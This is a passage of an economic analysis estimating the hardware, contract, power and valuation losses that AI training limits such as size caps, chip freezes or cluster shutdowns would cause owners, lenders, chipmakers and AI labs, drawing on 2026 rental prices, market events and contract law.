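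These rents come from a small market. Gartner (2026) expects customers to spend $42 billion on rented AI computing this year, while the world's AI equipment and sites have a book value of around $1 trillion. Customers pay $3 an hour when chips are scarce. If all owners put a quarter of their chips up for rent in the same month, they would get less than that.

Resale prices are even weaker evidence. Sellers ask $10,000 to $12,000 for a new A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory and about $7,800 for a refurbished one, and a Reddit commenter puts used cards at $2,000 to $4,000. Laurent (2026) collected these figures in *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* and warns that they do not establish a market-wide discount. In China, SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* reports one quote of 3.4 million yuan for a complete H100 server, equal to 40 months of rent at the highest rate in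 the Yangtze River Delta, but SMM considers a single quote too little evidence to support a conclusion.

A long lease may be more informative than a sale. In October a provider in eastern China was asking 84,000 yuan a month for H100 servers on a five-year contract, according to SMM's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates*. A one-year lease in the northwest cost 87,000 yuan a month. A customer who signs at the five-year price will be paying almost today's rent in 2031 for a chip that came out in 2022. The contract had not closed when SMM reported the price.

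### How far rents would fall

The effect of freed chips on rents depends on how much more computing the remaining customers rent when it gets cheaper, which economists call the elasticity of demand. A 1% cut in rent leads customers to rent about 2% more computing if the elasticity is 2, and about 0.5% more if it is 0.5.

Suppose the limit removes a share *s* of all demand while the number of chips stays the same. At the old rent, the remaining customers want only 1 − *s* of the chips. If the rent falls to a fraction *r* of its old level, their demand is multiplied by *r*^(−*e*), where *e* is the elasticity. Owners have rented out every chip again when (1 − *s*) × *r*^(−*e*) = 1, which gives

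> new rent ÷ old rent = (1 − s)^(1/e)

The owner's earnings fall by a larger percentage than the rent, because power and staff cost the same as before. In the table below, running costs are 20% of the old rent. For the freeze, the table also assumes that demand for computing from permitted uses would grow by 50% a year at constant rents. Both percentages are illustrative.

| Limit | Change | Elasticity 2 | Elasticity 0.5 |
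|---|---|---|---|
| Size cap, 5% of computing freed | Rent | −2.5% | −10% |
| | Earnings after running costs | −3% | −12% |
| Size cap or freeze, 25% freed, soon after adoption | Rent | −13% | −44% |
| | Earnings after running costs | −17% | −55% |
| Freeze, two years later | Rent | +30% | +185% |
| | Earnings after running costs | +37% | +231% |
| Shutdown, large clusters | Rent and earnings | −100% | −100% |

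Every owner who rents out similar chips takes the same percentage loss, including those whose customers never trained a model. Owners who use their chips themselves may lose no value. If Meta's accelerators keep ranking advertisements as before, they are worth as much to Meta as they were, so the limit strands none of that value even though the chips would sell for less.

Over a few weeks, the elasticity of demand looks closer to 0.5 than to 2. Tunguz (2026), in *GPU Spot Prices Surge 114% in Six Weeks*, reports that the hourly price of Nvidia's B200 rose from $2.31 to $4.95 between early March and mid-April. Few new chips can have arrived in that time, so the formula can be used in reverse to estimate how much demand grew. Demand at the old price must have grown by 46% if the elasticity is 0.5. If it is 2, demand must have grown 4.6-fold, which is hard to believe.

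Anthropic's accounts also support this. Serving customers cost it about 15 cents per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026, so even if rents fell 44%, it could cut prices by only about 6% while keeping its profit the same, a change its customers would hardly notice.

But developers also turn customers away. Anthropic says demand for its models has consistently exceeded its available computing. SMM describes a leading Chinese application that makes heavy free users wait a week and accepts no new subscribers. The first chips moved out of training would serve customers who are already waiting, and rents might barely change until those customers had been served. If Anthropic used all its research computing to serve customers, its capacity to serve them would roughly triple. Its revenue grew 45% in the third quarter, according to Asianet Newsable, and at that pace demand would fill the extra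 capacity in about nine months. Much of that growth came from new models, though, which a limit would make rarer.

A size cap leaves chip sales unrestricted, so buyers can also adjust by ordering fewer chips. If demand from permitted uses keeps growing as fast as the world's computing capacity has, a surplus of 25% amounts to less than four months of growth. Buyers could postpone orders for that long and rents would recover, with chipmakers bearing part of the loss. For an owner whose chips have four equally profitable years left, a 55% fall in earnings that lasts one year costs 14% of the chips' value. If permitted demand stagnates, the fall lasts for the rest of the chips' life.

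### Why a freeze could make old chips more valuable

A freeze begins with the same surplus but cuts off the supply of new chips. If permitted demand grows 50% a year, it absorbs the freed chips in under nine months, whatever the elasticity. After that, more customers compete for the same machines. In the table, an owner earns 37% more after two years if customers respond strongly to price, and more than three times as much if they do not. Without the freeze, newer accelerators would probably have pushed down the rents on old ones over those two years. If so, the stranded value would be negative, and the freeze would leave the owner better off.

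The shortage of 2026 was a mild version of this. New chips kept arriving, but too slowly, and rents rose even for chips that analysts had expected to be nearly worthless by now. Buyers began paying a premium of about $200 for 32-gigabyte versions of the V100, an Nvidia chip almost ten years old.

The gain may well be smaller than the table suggests. Better models drove much of the recent growth in demand, and after a freeze customers would keep using the same ones. Software would also keep improving. Anthropic says its Opus 5.5 model costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5, and similar savings in the computing needed for each task would leave some chips idle unless customers found more uses for them. The treaty draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would also permit a "modest expansion" of chip production, which would hold rents down. A government could tax the gain, or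 set it against compensation for owners who lose. Still, if it compensated every owner for an assumed fall in the value of existing chips, it might well pay some who had gained from the freeze.

### What a shutdown leaves

If large clusters are shut down, elasticity does not matter because their owners have nothing to rent out. Resale prices do not help much either, because sellers can ask the A100 and H100 prices above only if buyers expect to run the chips, and a worldwide shutdown would leave few such buyers.

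Small clusters that escaped the order would rent for much more. If 90% of the world's computing were shut down and permitted users still wanted 75% of the old amount, the formula gives a 2.7-fold rise in rent with an elasticity of 2 and a 56-fold rise with 0.5. Nobody would pay 56 times today's rent, so the 56-fold figure is mostly a sign that the formula fails this far from present prices.

If a limit shuts down a large cluster, the owner loses what the cluster would have been worth without the limit, minus its scrap value. Nearly all the uncertainty about the cost of a shutdown therefore comes from uncertainty about what the cluster would have been worth, and investors changed their minds about that very quickly in the autumn of 2026.

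### The sell-off of October 2026

The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite reached a record on 6 October, and AI shares began to fall soon afterwards. In the month to 23 October, an index of American-listed chipmakers lost 14% and CoreWeave lost more than 38%, according to The Business Times' *The AI frenzy gets a reality check*. By mid-October, CoreWeave's bonds cost less than 80 cents per dollar of face value, which usually means that investors fear a default. Their yield was close to 15%, according to Mint. Bonds for Hyperion, a data center project backed by Meta, were just under 92 cents, and those for Project Excalibur, backed by Microsoft, were below 88.

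The reasons investors gave had little to do with a limit on training. OpenAI had postponed its sale of shares until 2027. Its annualized revenue was $20 billion below what it had signaled, according to the Financial Times, and Anthropic's growth was slowing. About $18 billion of loans for an Oracle data center in New Mexico had run into trouble because permits for its power supply were delayed. Investors also disliked that AI companies finance their own customers.

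Rents did not fall with share prices. Ornn's data showed them still far above January's level in late October, and SMM's 19 Chinese price indices did not change for four trading days in the middle of the month. Yet John Lovelock, Gartner's chief forecaster, told CNBC that the industry had "more compute capacity than we have demand". He was partly thinking of computing that developers give away to free users, which is still demand in the rental market. At Anthropic such use was at most 7% of computing, so it cannot explain much of the difference between his view and the rental data.

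Rents and share prices can both be right, because a rent reflects this month's shortage, while a share price depends on profits many years ahead, much of which would come from chips nobody has bought yet. Neoclouds also earn much of their income from contracts they signed when rents were lower, and they have fixed interest to pay.

By 25 November prices had fallen further. CoreWeave's notes due in 2031, sold in April, traded near 72 cents on the dollar, according to Hindustan Times' *Wall Street Can’t Seem to Find Its Footing in the Chaos*. The brief removal of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had added to the turmoil. In *AI stock rout deepens but damage is limited by afternoon bounce*, Chauhan attributes part of the decline to Democratic victories in the midterm elections, which raised the prospect of more regulation and a slower, costlier expansion.

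### Gartner's two figures for write-downs

On 14 October Gartner warned that AI companies might have to write off much of what they are building, and CoreWeave's shares fell by as much as 17% that day. News reports give the amount as $3.5 trillion or $4 trillion, and both figures come from Gartner. IT-Online's *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment* (2026), which closely follows the firm's announcement, reports that more than $3.5 trillion of spending could be exposed by the end of 2030 and more than $4 trillion of asset value through 2032. The larger figure appears in the title of Gartner's report, which ServerNews' *Gartner* gives as *Prepare for AI Market Consolidation: Capital Write-Downs Could Exceed $4 Trillion by 2032*. The two figures are running totals for the same scenario at different dates, so adding them would count most of the money twice.

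Gartner estimates that data center owners would need $8.5 trillion in revenue through 2030 to cover their announced capital spending, the cost of financing it and a 12% return. It expects them to receive at most $3.6 trillion. The $4.9 trillion gap, which some reports treat as the loss, is larger than either write-down figure because it includes profit that owners hoped for. An owner whose data center returns 5% has missed the 12% target but has not lost the money spent on it.

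Most of the spending at risk has not happened yet. Gartner expects spending of nearly $1 trillion in 2026 and another $6 trillion between 2027 and 2030, and its warning applies only if companies keep spending at that rate. A freeze in 2027 would stop most of these purchases and, if Gartner is right, save owners from many bad investments. The $4 trillion is therefore not an estimate of what a limit would strand, because it includes machines that the limit would have prevented companies from buying.

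Gartner's forecast that over 80% of neoclouds will lose their independence by 2030 is relevant to what existing hardware would earn without a limit. Hyperscalers, by contrast, can support their AI spending from other businesses for years. Waiting for demand to catch up is also harder than in earlier booms. By 2001 only a few percent of the optical fiber American companies had laid was in use. The cables lasted for decades, and people who bought them cheaply did well, but The Business Times estimates that an accelerator may pay its way for only two to five years.

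### Losses that were coming anyway

If a slump would have caused some of the owners' losses even without the limit, paying for those losses would compensate owners for a bad forecast. It would also treat them better than investors who made the same mistake in an industry that no government restricted.

Owners in financial trouble will disagree, and debt makes their case look stronger than it is. Suppose a neocloud collects $100 million a year in rent, spends $20 million on running costs and owes its lenders $75 million a year, which leaves $5 million. If a limit lowers rents by 13%, earnings after running costs fall from $80 million to about $67 million, and the company can no longer pay its debts. The shareholders may lose everything and will say, truthfully, that the company was solvent until the limit came. But the machines still earn about 83% of what they earned before, for whoever owns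 them next. The limit stranded about 17% of the machines' value, and the shareholders' proportional loss is larger because the company had so little left after paying its lenders.

Such a company would have a strong incentive to blame the government. A court will not compensate shareholders because their company borrowed too much, but it may listen to a claim that a new law destroyed the business. Politicians may be easier to persuade than courts. Ramzanali (2026) notes in *After the AI Crash*, written when no limit was in prospect, that companies have already floated the idea of a bailout. He opposes one and wants Congress to turn stranded data centers into a public cloud instead. A limit adopted during a crash would give the same companies a better argument for public money.

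Using the market price from the day before adoption would seem to solve the problem, since it already includes the slump. It has a fault of its own, because it also includes the chance of a limit. If investors put that chance at *q*, then

> price before adoption = (1 − q) × value without the limit + q × value with the limit

Suppose a cluster is worth $15 million without a limit and $8 million with one, and investors think the probability of a limit, *q*, is 30%. The cluster trades at $12.9 million. When the government imposes the limit, the price drops by $4.9 million, although the limit strands $7 million. An official who set compensation equal to the drop would underpay by 30%. To correct for this, the official would have to divide the drop by 1 − *q*, but nobody can observe *q*.

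The owner's records from before the limit may be better evidence, especially its write-downs and its forecasts to lenders. Even these can conflict with market prices. The week CoreWeave's bonds fell to distressed prices, its chief executive, Mike Intrator, wrote in a memo that the company's order backlog was more than enough to support its debt, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS, IREN Stocks Tumble*. If a limit had arrived that week, the company could have cited the memo to claim a larger loss, and the government could have cited the bond prices to argue for a smaller one.

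## Contracts for power, space, chips and credit

An AI chip may be profitable to run for only two to five years, but its owner has often agreed to rent the building around it for 15 or 20. If a limit makes the chip useless, the owner may still owe the rent. AI companies have also signed long contracts with power plant owners, utilities, suppliers and lenders, and the largest run to hundreds of billions of dollars. These amounts overstate what a limit would destroy, because the party owed the money counts it as an asset, much of it would pay for goods that have not been made yet, and many customers have a right to cancel.

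The terms vary from one contract to the next, but this is the usual pattern:

| Contract | Who owes what | Typical length | If a limit bans the activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power purchase agreement | The data center's owner or tenant buys a plant's output at an agreed price | 15–20 years | Payment usually continues, but the buyer may resell the power |
| Utility tariff with a minimum payment | The data center pays for the capacity it reserved, used or not | 10–15 years | The minimum or an exit fee is due, and other customers may cover the rest |
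| Data center lease | The tenant pays rent to the building's owner | 15–20 years | Rent usually continues |
| Cloud capacity contract | An AI developer pays a cloud company for the use of its chips | About 5 years | The cloud company need not supply banned computing, and the customer may be able to leave |
| Chip or memory order | The buyer pays for parts or reserves a factory's capacity | 1–4 years | The supplier need not deliver banned goods, but deposits and reservation fees may be lost |
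| Loan secured on chips | The chips' owner repays a lender | About 5 years | The debt stays due, and the lender may seize the chips |

Take-or-pay contracts require the buyer to pay whether or not it uses the product. Other contracts let the buyer leave for a termination fee, which caps the buyer's loss.

OpenAI has made the largest commitments. In November 2025, Sam Altman put its computing commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. By February 2026, the company was telling investors that its target was about $600 billion through 2030. The periods differ, but the lower figure suggests that part of the $1.4 trillion was never firm.

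Oracle, one of OpenAI's main suppliers, reported that at the end of November 2025 it had $248 billion of leases that had not yet begun. Nearly all were for data centers and cloud capacity, with terms of 15 to 19 years. Its contract with OpenAI, reportedly worth $300 billion, lasts about five years, so Oracle will need new customers for most of the leases' terms even if no government limits AI. Meta chose a shorter first term of four years for its lease on Hyperion, its Louisiana campus. In exchange, it gave investors a guarantee of the campus's value for the first 16 years, so leaving early could still be expensive.

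### When a ban excuses a party from its contract

A change-in-law clause settles in advance who bears the cost of a new rule. Without one, a company would probably turn to the force majeure clause, which excuses a party when an outside event, such as a war or a government order, keeps it from performing. American courts read these clauses strictly, according to *Force Majeure and the AI Data Center Buildout*, a guide by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that litigates such disputes. In New York, the clause must specifically include the event that prevented performance, and courts limit catch-all phrases to events like the ones listed. Delaware courts are more willing to enforce broad wording agreed between sophisticated companies.

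These rules help a party that promised to do something that has since become illegal much more than one that promised to pay. In 2022 a Delaware court held that Regal, a cinema chain, still owed rent on its premises in a mall that the government had closed during the pandemic. An AI company under a shutdown order would be in a similar position, because the order would stop it from using its building but not from paying for it.

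A party that cannot perform at its own site may still have to perform elsewhere. When a winter storm stopped some wind farms from generating, a New York court noted that their owners had promised electricity, whatever its source, and should have bought it from others. A neocloud that had to switch off one cluster might likewise have to rent chips at a permitted site to serve its customers.

A size cap would excuse companies from very few of their contracts, because buying power, leasing space and running inference would all stay lawful and would only become less profitable. Kyocera, which made solar panels, argued that a trade war between the United States and China had made a supply contract unprofitable. A Michigan court ruled against it in 2015 because low prices had caused the problem and no act of government had stopped it from performing. In an earlier New York case, a company closed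 a plant because environmental rules had made it too costly to run, and the court treated the closure as voluntary.

A limit would also be less likely to excuse a company from a recent contract, because some courts excuse only events that the parties could not have foreseen. Quinn Emanuel lists regulatory scrutiny of large data centers among the risks that companies can no longer call a surprise. The Sanders and Casar bill to pause advanced AI has been public since September 2026, so a company that signed later without a change-in-law clause would have trouble arguing that a limit was unforeseeable.

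Courts also ask whether the party would have failed to perform anyway, which is similar to asking for the baseline in an estimate of stranded value. In one case, a gas seller lost after blaming government orders for its failure to deliver, when it had moved the buyer down its priority list hours before the orders came.

An excuse under one contract does not automatically apply to the next. If a freeze excuses Nvidia from delivering chips to a neocloud, the neocloud may still owe rent on an empty building, and its customers may be free to cancel. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic can terminate a $45 billion agreement with Nscale if Nscale misses its deadlines for financing or delivery. Unless the contract extends those deadlines after a government order, a freeze could release Anthropic at no cost while Nscale is still responsible for its own costs.

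### Oracle's notice for Project Jupiter

A dispute over a New Mexico data center gives some idea of how companies would use these clauses. Project Jupiter is a $165 billion campus that Oracle is developing for OpenAI. A unit of the investment firm Blue Owl is building it, and Oracle will be the main tenant. *New Mexico Rejects Gas Pipeline for Oracle's 2.5GW Project Jupiter Data Center* (Oladimeji, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the State Land Office rejected the 17-mile gas pipeline meant to supply the campus's own planned power plant.

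In September Oracle sent the developer a force majeure notice. Oracle wanted to be able to delay its payments if the campus misses its 2028 opening date, but was not trying to leave the project, according to Wheatley (2026), *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center*. Blue Owl replied that the notice "does not change the financial commitments". Oracle also said that the project was on schedule, so the notice looks like a precaution. It still hurt Oracle's shares, which fell as much as 7% that day, according to Asianet Newsable's *ORCL Stock Slides To Early August Levels*.

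The contract is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the claim would succeed. Government action and permit delays can count as force majeure if the clause covers them. But Blue Owl could argue that Oracle's side caused some of the delay. Oracle replaced the planned gas turbines with fuel cells in April and changed the design again in October. The state's lawyers then wrote that such late revisions left the permit application "not ready for primetime", according to KRWG's *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (2026).

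Ashraf reports in *OpenAI-Linked Oracle Data Center Reportedly Faces Fresh Power Permit Delay* that the company building the power plant has since given up its right to a permit decision by 23 November, to avoid a possible denial. In early November the finished buildings still had no power. KRWG reports that Governor-elect Deb Haaland plans to pause large data center development by executive order on her first day in office. If her order covers Jupiter, Oracle will have a better argument for paying later than a slow permit gives it. A permanent limit would raise the harder question of whether Oracle had to pay at all.

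### Power that someone else could use

Electricity is easier to resell than an AI data center, provided a power line reaches another buyer. Some of the largest AI power contracts are with nuclear plants that can supply the grid. In June 2025, Amazon agreed to buy up to 1,920 megawatts from Talen Energy's Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania through 2042, a deal that Talen valued at $18 billion. In 2024, Microsoft signed a 20-year contract for the output of a reactor at Three Mile Island, about 835 megawatts, so that its owner, Constellation, could restart it. If Amazon or Microsoft stopped needing the power, households and factories could use it, though they might pay less. The Three Mile Island restart would probably not have gone ahead without Microsoft's contract, but a reactor that is already running is cheap to keep running.

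The loss on a power contract depends on the gap between the contract price and the resale price:

> loss = energy per year × (contract price − resale price), added up over the remaining years and discounted

Suppose a data center has a take-or-pay contract for 500 megawatts around the clock, with 15 years left (the numbers are invented). It must pay for 4.38 million megawatt-hours a year at $80 each, or $350 million a year and $5.3 billion over the 15 years. If a shutdown closes the data center and the owner resells the power at $50, the owner loses $30 on each megawatt-hour, or $131 million a year. Discounted at 8% a year, those losses have a present value of $1.1 billion, about a fifth of the $5.3 billion.

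If a slump would have emptied the data center anyway and forced the owner to resell the power at $60, the limit accounts for only $10 of the $30 loss, or about $375 million. An owner who signed when power was cheap could make money by reselling it. If the contract allows the owner to leave for a fee of $1 billion, the owner will pay the fee, and the power plant will bear the remaining $0.1 billion of the loss.

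This loss comes on top of the lost value of the chips. Estimates of a closed cluster's lost earnings usually subtract the cost of power, assuming the owner can stop paying for it. Under a take-or-pay contract the owner must keep paying, so it loses whatever it cannot recover by reselling the power. The world's AI equipment would draw very roughly 30 gigawatts. If all of it closed on the terms in this example, the loss on power would be about $67 billion, compared with around $1 trillion of equipment and sites. A worldwide shutdown would probably push the resale price below $50, which would increase the loss, but many owners do not have such long contracts, which would reduce it.

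Plants that serve a single campus are harder to reuse. Oracle (2026) announced in April that Jupiter would have up to 2.45 gigawatts of fuel cells, and the plant will run independently of the local grid (Pitcock, 2026, *Building a Sustainable Future in New Mexico*). If the campus closed, someone would have to build a connection before anyone else could use the power. New Mexico law is another obstacle, because a private power network of this kind is exempt from state regulation unless it seeks to sell to a public utility (Guzman, 2026, *How a law to allow microgrids made way*), and a utility is the most likely buyer. The owner would at least save the cost of fuel. If the 500 megawatts in the example came from an isolated gas plant that burned $30 of gas per megawatt-hour, switching it off would leave a loss of $50 per megawatt-hour instead of $30, or $1.9 billion in all. Fuel cells could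 also be moved and sold, which is rarely practical for a large turbine plant.

A separate power plant protects households. Pitcock, an Oracle executive, writes that Jupiter will have no effect on residents' bills and that Oracle will pay all its energy costs. Households are at greater risk when a regulated utility builds plants and lines for a data center, because the utility normally recovers approved investments from its customers. If the data center leaves, the other customers may have to pay its share.

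Suppose a utility spends $3 billion on a gas plant and power lines for one campus and recovers the money evenly over 30 years, but the campus's owner has agreed to pay for only 15 years. If a limit closes the campus after year five, $2.5 billion is still unrecovered. A solvent owner that keeps paying until year 15 reduces this to $1.5 billion, but a bankrupt one may leave the full $2.5 billion. The last $1.5 billion was at risk even without a limit, since the owner could leave after 15 years. Entergy's plan for Hyperion has a similar mismatch, because Meta signed up for 15 years and gas plants commonly run for 30 or more. Where regional demand is growing, other customers may need the plant anyway and lose little.

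Regulators have begun to reduce the risk to households. In July 2025 Ohio's regulator ordered new large data centers served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. They must also show they can afford these payments, and pay an exit fee if they leave early. These rules move most of the loss from households to data center owners, who will have a stronger reason to ask the government for compensation.

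### Nvidia's $390 billion of orders

Nvidia buys parts long before it sells chips. Its commitments to suppliers were $95.2 billion in January 2026, according to its *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary*. They reached $119 billion in April, $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. The latest increase came mostly from memory that Nvidia ordered several years ahead. The payments fall due as follows:

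| Nvidia's fiscal year | Period | Amount due |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 (remainder) | To January 2027 | $69 billion |
| 2028 | February 2027 to January 2028 | $203 billion |
| 2029 | February 2028 to January 2029 | $92 billion |
| 2030 and later | From February 2029 | $26 billion |

A size cap would leave these orders lawful, but a freeze would leave Nvidia committed to buying parts for chips that nobody could install. Assuming Nvidia added no orders in the meantime, a freeze starting in February 2027 would leave $321 billion outstanding, and one starting a year later would leave $118 billion.

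Nobody has yet made most of the parts, and canceling an order saves the cost of making them. Nvidia's gross margin of about 75% gives an idea of how large the saving is. In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia (2026) reported production costs of 25 cents per dollar of sales. Suppose a customer has ordered chips for $100, which is also what they are worth to it. Nvidia owes its suppliers $25 for the parts, and the parts would cost the suppliers $10 to make. A freeze then stops the whole chain before production starts, and the factories have no other work. Compared with a completed sale, each party gains or loses as follows:

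| Who can cancel | Customer | Nvidia | Suppliers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0 | −$75 | −$15 | −$90 |
| Only the customer | 0 | −$100 | +$10 | −$90 |
| Nobody | −$100 | 0 | +$10 | −$90 |

The contracts determine who bears the loss, but not its total. When Nvidia cannot cancel, its suppliers gain, because they receive the full price without producing anything. An official who added the two orders would report $125 at risk, although the three companies together lose $90. The loss would be smaller still if the factories could switch to other products, as memory makers partly can.

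The $90 is all expected profit, not money already spent. At Nvidia's July ratio, $390 billion of parts would go into products worth about $1.6 trillion, so the profit Nvidia could lose is far more than the value of the parts orders. Nvidia's share price already reflects much of that profit, so an estimate that includes the fall in the shares should not also add the canceled sales.

Even without a limit, companies might have been left holding some of those chips with no data center to put them in. Goldman Sachs expects only half of planned data center capacity to be built in the near term, according to The Week's *Data centers*, and Bernstein considers about 35% of the planned American projects credible.

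### Guarantees, loans and double counting

Tom's Hardware puts Nvidia's total commitments at $540 billion, made up of the $390 billion owed to suppliers, $32 billion of agreements with neoclouds and $118 billion of guarantees. The total excludes another $102 billion that Nvidia has promised to pay for cloud services and data center leases, mostly for its own research. The items carry very different risks. Nvidia has to pay for parts if suppliers deliver them, but it pays on a guarantee only if someone else defaults, and as of November it had never had to pay on one.

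Most of the guarantees support a campus that SB Energy, a company majority-owned by Japan's SoftBank, is building in Ohio. OpenAI will lease each building for 20 years, and Nvidia has promised to cover up to $105 billion if a partner fails to pay. According to ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías* (2026), the guarantee takes effect for each building when it is ready for use. Nvidia expects the first building to be ready in its 2029 fiscal year, which starts in February 2028. Nvidia's exposure then grows with each new building and later shrinks as OpenAI pays rent. If a freeze came in 2027, Nvidia would owe nothing under this guarantee, and SB Energy and its lenders would be left with unfinished buildings. A shutdown in 2032 could cost Nvidia tens of billions of dollars if OpenAI then stopped paying.

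The $105 billion is also a sum of payments over two decades, without discounting. If it represents 20 equal annual rent payments, they are worth about $52 billion today at a discount rate of 8%. The same rent can also appear in three companies' figures, because OpenAI owes it, SB Energy expects to receive it, and Nvidia guarantees it. If OpenAI fails to pay and Nvidia covers the rent, SB Energy loses nothing. Adding the three figures would count the same rent three times.

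SB Energy's contracts could bring in $430 billion, mostly from OpenAI, but the company must first raise or spend $174 billion to fulfill them, and it has not yet completed a data center. If a limit ended the contracts before construction, SB Energy would lose the potential revenue but avoid the construction costs. The difference is at most $256 billion over many years, before subtracting running costs and interest.

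Many companies would renegotiate before going to court. Cipher, a former cryptocurrency miner that is building a data center in Texas for Anthropic's use, recently got more time to deliver it by agreeing to pay the first $359 million of cost overruns. A landlord that couldn't find another tenant would have good reason to accept lower rent, especially if the existing tenant might otherwise go bankrupt.

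Loans secured on chips shift some losses from owners to lenders. In 2024 CoreWeave arranged to borrow up to $7.5 billion from a group led by the investment firms Blackstone and Magnetar, secured on its chips and its contracts with customers. A limit can reduce the value of the chips and the contracts at once. Suppose a neocloud has chips worth $100 million and owes $70 million on them. If a limit halves the value of the chips and the company has no other assets, its shareholders lose $30 million and its lenders lose $20 million. The stranded value is $50 million, and adding the $70 million loan to it would overstate the loss at $120 million, more than the chips were originally worth.

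## How much of chipmaker and lab valuations rests on continued scaling

On 4 December 2026 Nvidia's market value was about $3.35 trillion, roughly three times the book value of all the world's AI chips and data centers. Its share price includes profit from chips it has yet to sell, just as the valuations of AI developers, or labs, include revenue from models they have yet to train. A limit that prevented those sales and training runs would cause owners an expectation loss, meaning the loss of future profits they had hoped for. Whether anyone would owe them compensation is a separate legal question.

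Analysts can estimate the loss from a company's current earnings, a simulation of the economy under a pause, or how share prices moved on a day when a limit came to seem more likely. Each method gives the loss for the whole company, including its clusters and contracts, so adding the result to an estimate for hardware would count some losses twice. Companies also own parts of each other. Nvidia put $30 billion into OpenAI in March, according to *Nvidia-Aktie* (2026), a German article on Nvidia's shares, and this stake is part of both companies' value.

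### Nvidia's growth value

A company that earns the same profit every year forever is worth that profit divided by the discount rate, which is the yearly return investors demand. At 10%, a profit of $10 a year is worth $100. Anything investors pay above that is growth value:

> growth value = market value − annual earnings ÷ discount rate

NVIDIA reported net income of $65.3 billion for the quarter to 25 October, an annual rate of $261 billion. According to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA (NASDAQ:NVDA) Stock Price Up 2.7%*, the company was worth $3.78 trillion on 1 December, at $156.67 a share. The shares fell to about $139 by the close on 4 December, which gives the $3.35 trillion valuation used here.

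| | Discount rate 8% | Discount rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Value of present earnings, continued forever | $3.27 trillion | $2.61 trillion |
| Growth value | $0.08 trillion | $0.74 trillion |
| Growth value as a share of market value | 2% | 22% |

Growth value depends as much on the earnings figure used as on the discount rate. MarketBeat's price-to-earnings ratio implies a profit of about $225 billion over the past four quarters. With that figure, growth value rises to $0.5 trillion at an 8% discount rate and $1.1 trillion at 10%.

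Even the higher figures are small for a company whose revenue doubled in a year. Nvidia's shares trade at about 15 times its profit over the past four quarters, while the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, trades at about 17 times expected earnings, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026). Investors evidently doubt that Nvidia's profits will last. A growth value near zero can therefore be the net of two large amounts, a positive one for the chance that sales keep growing fast and a negative one for the chance that they collapse.

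Growth value also changes quickly. At its record close in October, Nvidia was worth about $5.7 trillion. Based on the earnings known at the time, its growth value was $2.7 trillion at a discount rate of 8% and $3.3 trillion at 10%. Most of that growth value disappeared in two months, although no government had adopted a limit on frontier AI.

### What Nvidia would sell if customers stopped expanding

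The formula assumes that Nvidia could keep its present earnings without growth, but it probably could not. Its customers need new chips only to expand or to replace old ones, so a customer that stops expanding buys far fewer than before.

Nvidia has sold $642 billion of data center equipment since February 2022. If customers bought only enough to replace that equipment every six years, they would spend an average of $107 billion a year, 25% of the $430 billion annual rate in the latest quarter. The table below adds Nvidia's other revenue, about $33 billion a year, with profit held at 56% of revenue.

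| What customers buy | Yearly profit | Value of that profit (10% to 8%) | Loss from $3.35 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacements every 3 years | $139 billion | $1.4–1.7 trillion | $1.6–2.0 trillion |
| Replacements every 5 years | $91 billion | $0.9–1.1 trillion | $2.2–2.4 trillion |
| Replacements every 6 years | $79 billion | $0.8–1.0 trillion | $2.4–2.6 trillion |
| No data center equipment | $18 billion | $0.2 trillion | $3.1–3.2 trillion |

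The first three rows apply to a freeze that lets owners replace worn-out chips, and the last applies to one that allows no new chips. If owners replace chips every five or six years, about 70% of Nvidia's market value depends on its customers' expansion, compared with 2% to 22% under the growth value formula. The same calculation at October's record price gives a loss of $4.6 trillion to $4.9 trillion, twice as much, so when an official measures the loss can affect the figure more than how long a chip lasts.

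The assumptions probably favor Nvidia. To keep its profit margin, it would have to cut research and staff as fast as its sales fell. Replacement sales would also start well below the average, because customers bought most of their chips in the past two years. But a treaty that allowed a "modest expansion" of chip production, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft does, would leave Nvidia with more sales than the table shows.

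If Michael Burry is right that accelerators last only about three years, Nvidia would lose less from a freeze that permitted replacement, because its customers would replace their chips sooner. A short chip life has the opposite implication for data center owners.

A size cap would leave chip sales lawful, so Nvidia's loss would depend on whether customers kept expanding to serve users. Investors seem to think that expansion depends heavily on the labs' growth. On 4 December The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months before. That day CoreWeave's shares fell 12.2%, Nebius's (another neocloud) 11.5% and Oracle's 9.5%, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as OpenAI Sinks Tech Stocks*. OpenAI had not announced any cut in infrastructure spending. *Nvidia-Aktie* explains that investors doubted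 OpenAI's ability to pay for future orders, since it has committed more than $750 billion to data centers through 2030.

Nvidia's own 7.8% fall that day is harder to interpret. The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) links it to a report that the company was delaying its quarterly filing, a day after senators questioned its chief executive, Jensen Huang.

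### OpenAI and Anthropic

The growth value formula does not work for the labs because they have no steady profit to project forward. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Nvidia's CEO Exit Reshapes the AI Trade* (2026) reports that OpenAI recently raised $15 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion before the new money, with an operating margin of −109%. The article summarizes a finance podcast, so its figures are less reliable than audited accounts. On $50 billion of revenue, that margin means a loss of about $55 billion a year. At a discount rate of 8%, the same loss every year forever would be worth −$680 billion. The formula would then put OpenAI's growth value at $1.9 trillion, much more than the whole company is worth.

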